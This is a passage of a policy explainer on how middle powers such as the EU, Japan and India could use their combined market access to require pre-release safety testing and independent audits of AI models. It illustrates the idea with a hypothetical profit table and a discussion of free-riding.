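Governments also need a say in writing the standards used in the tests. The UN's Global Dialogue gives each member a place to speak, but delegates without technical staff may struggle to question a complex proposal. Training and a role in writing the standards therefore work best together. Poorer countries that receive only training may end up enforcing rules that others wrote.

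### Can middle powers use their markets?

Middle powers are countries with considerable economic or diplomatic weight that don't lead in AI. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that building international safety frameworks now falls to them, because the US and China have both put their own interests first. Blomquist and colleagues likewise suggest that countries that have advanced AI but aren't part of this rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", though the two rivals have the most advanced AI.

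PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers use access to their combined markets as leverage. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would require AI developers to test their models before release and accept independent audits in exchange for access.

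A group of countries would make the decision, although its members would be on several continents. The host government would keep its authority over the laboratories, and the group would control only who sells in its markets. People elsewhere would benefit if developers used the same safeguards everywhere.

The group's power would depend on its size. Imagine that its requirements would cost a developer 500 million a year, including the cost of delays, and that the developer's annual profits in the members' markets were as follows:

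| Member | Developer's profit (millions) |
|---|---|
| European Union | 400 |
| Japan | 120 |
| India | 60 |
| South Korea | 50 |
| Brazil | 40 |
| South Africa | 10 |
| **Total** | **680** |

No member acting alone could make the developer comply, but together they could, because the developer would rather spend 500 million on complying than lose 680 million by leaving. Without the EU, the developer would lose only 280 million by leaving, so it would leave.

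Japan could drop out and the remaining 560 million would still be enough. Japanese customers would enjoy a safer model while their government avoided a quarrel with the United States. But if India and South Korea also dropped out, only 450 million would remain and the plan would fail. The middle powers would therefore face the same temptation to free ride as the rivals they hope to influence. They could reduce this temptation by refusing to share test results and incident warnings with countries that leave.

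Members would also have to be willing to go without a model that failed, which would hurt a country whose hospitals and companies depend on it. Brookings argues that middle powers can't match either superpower across the whole of AI, and should aim only for enough capacity and choice to bargain. A government can more credibly threaten to exclude an unsafe supplier if its hospitals can switch to another within a week.

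The United States could retaliate with tariffs or restrictions on chips. India, Japan and South Korea joined the American declaration of 15 November, and Brazil is subject to the new licensing rule. Middle powers may also prefer to deal with both superpowers. Australia, for example, signed the American declaration and within days agreed to a separate dialogue with China on AI safety, governance and use (udn's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*).

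Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that advocates of AI safety should turn from global governance to the national interests of middle powers. The two aims can overlap here. A test that protects Indian users serves India's own interests, even if it also makes the model safer in Peru. Governments are more likely to maintain a rule requiring such a test than one that mainly benefits people abroad.

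Rules on sales would not cover models that companies use only internally, so the group would have to make access depend on how a company runs its internal tests as well as on the model it wants to sell. Even then, the group would have little influence over a developer that needs no foreign customers, or over an open-weight model that anyone can download.

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to develop a common agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The middle powers could start with the EU, which already has the legal power to demand access to models. If other members of the group accepted European test results and added tests in their own languages, a developer could qualify for every market without repeating the work six times.
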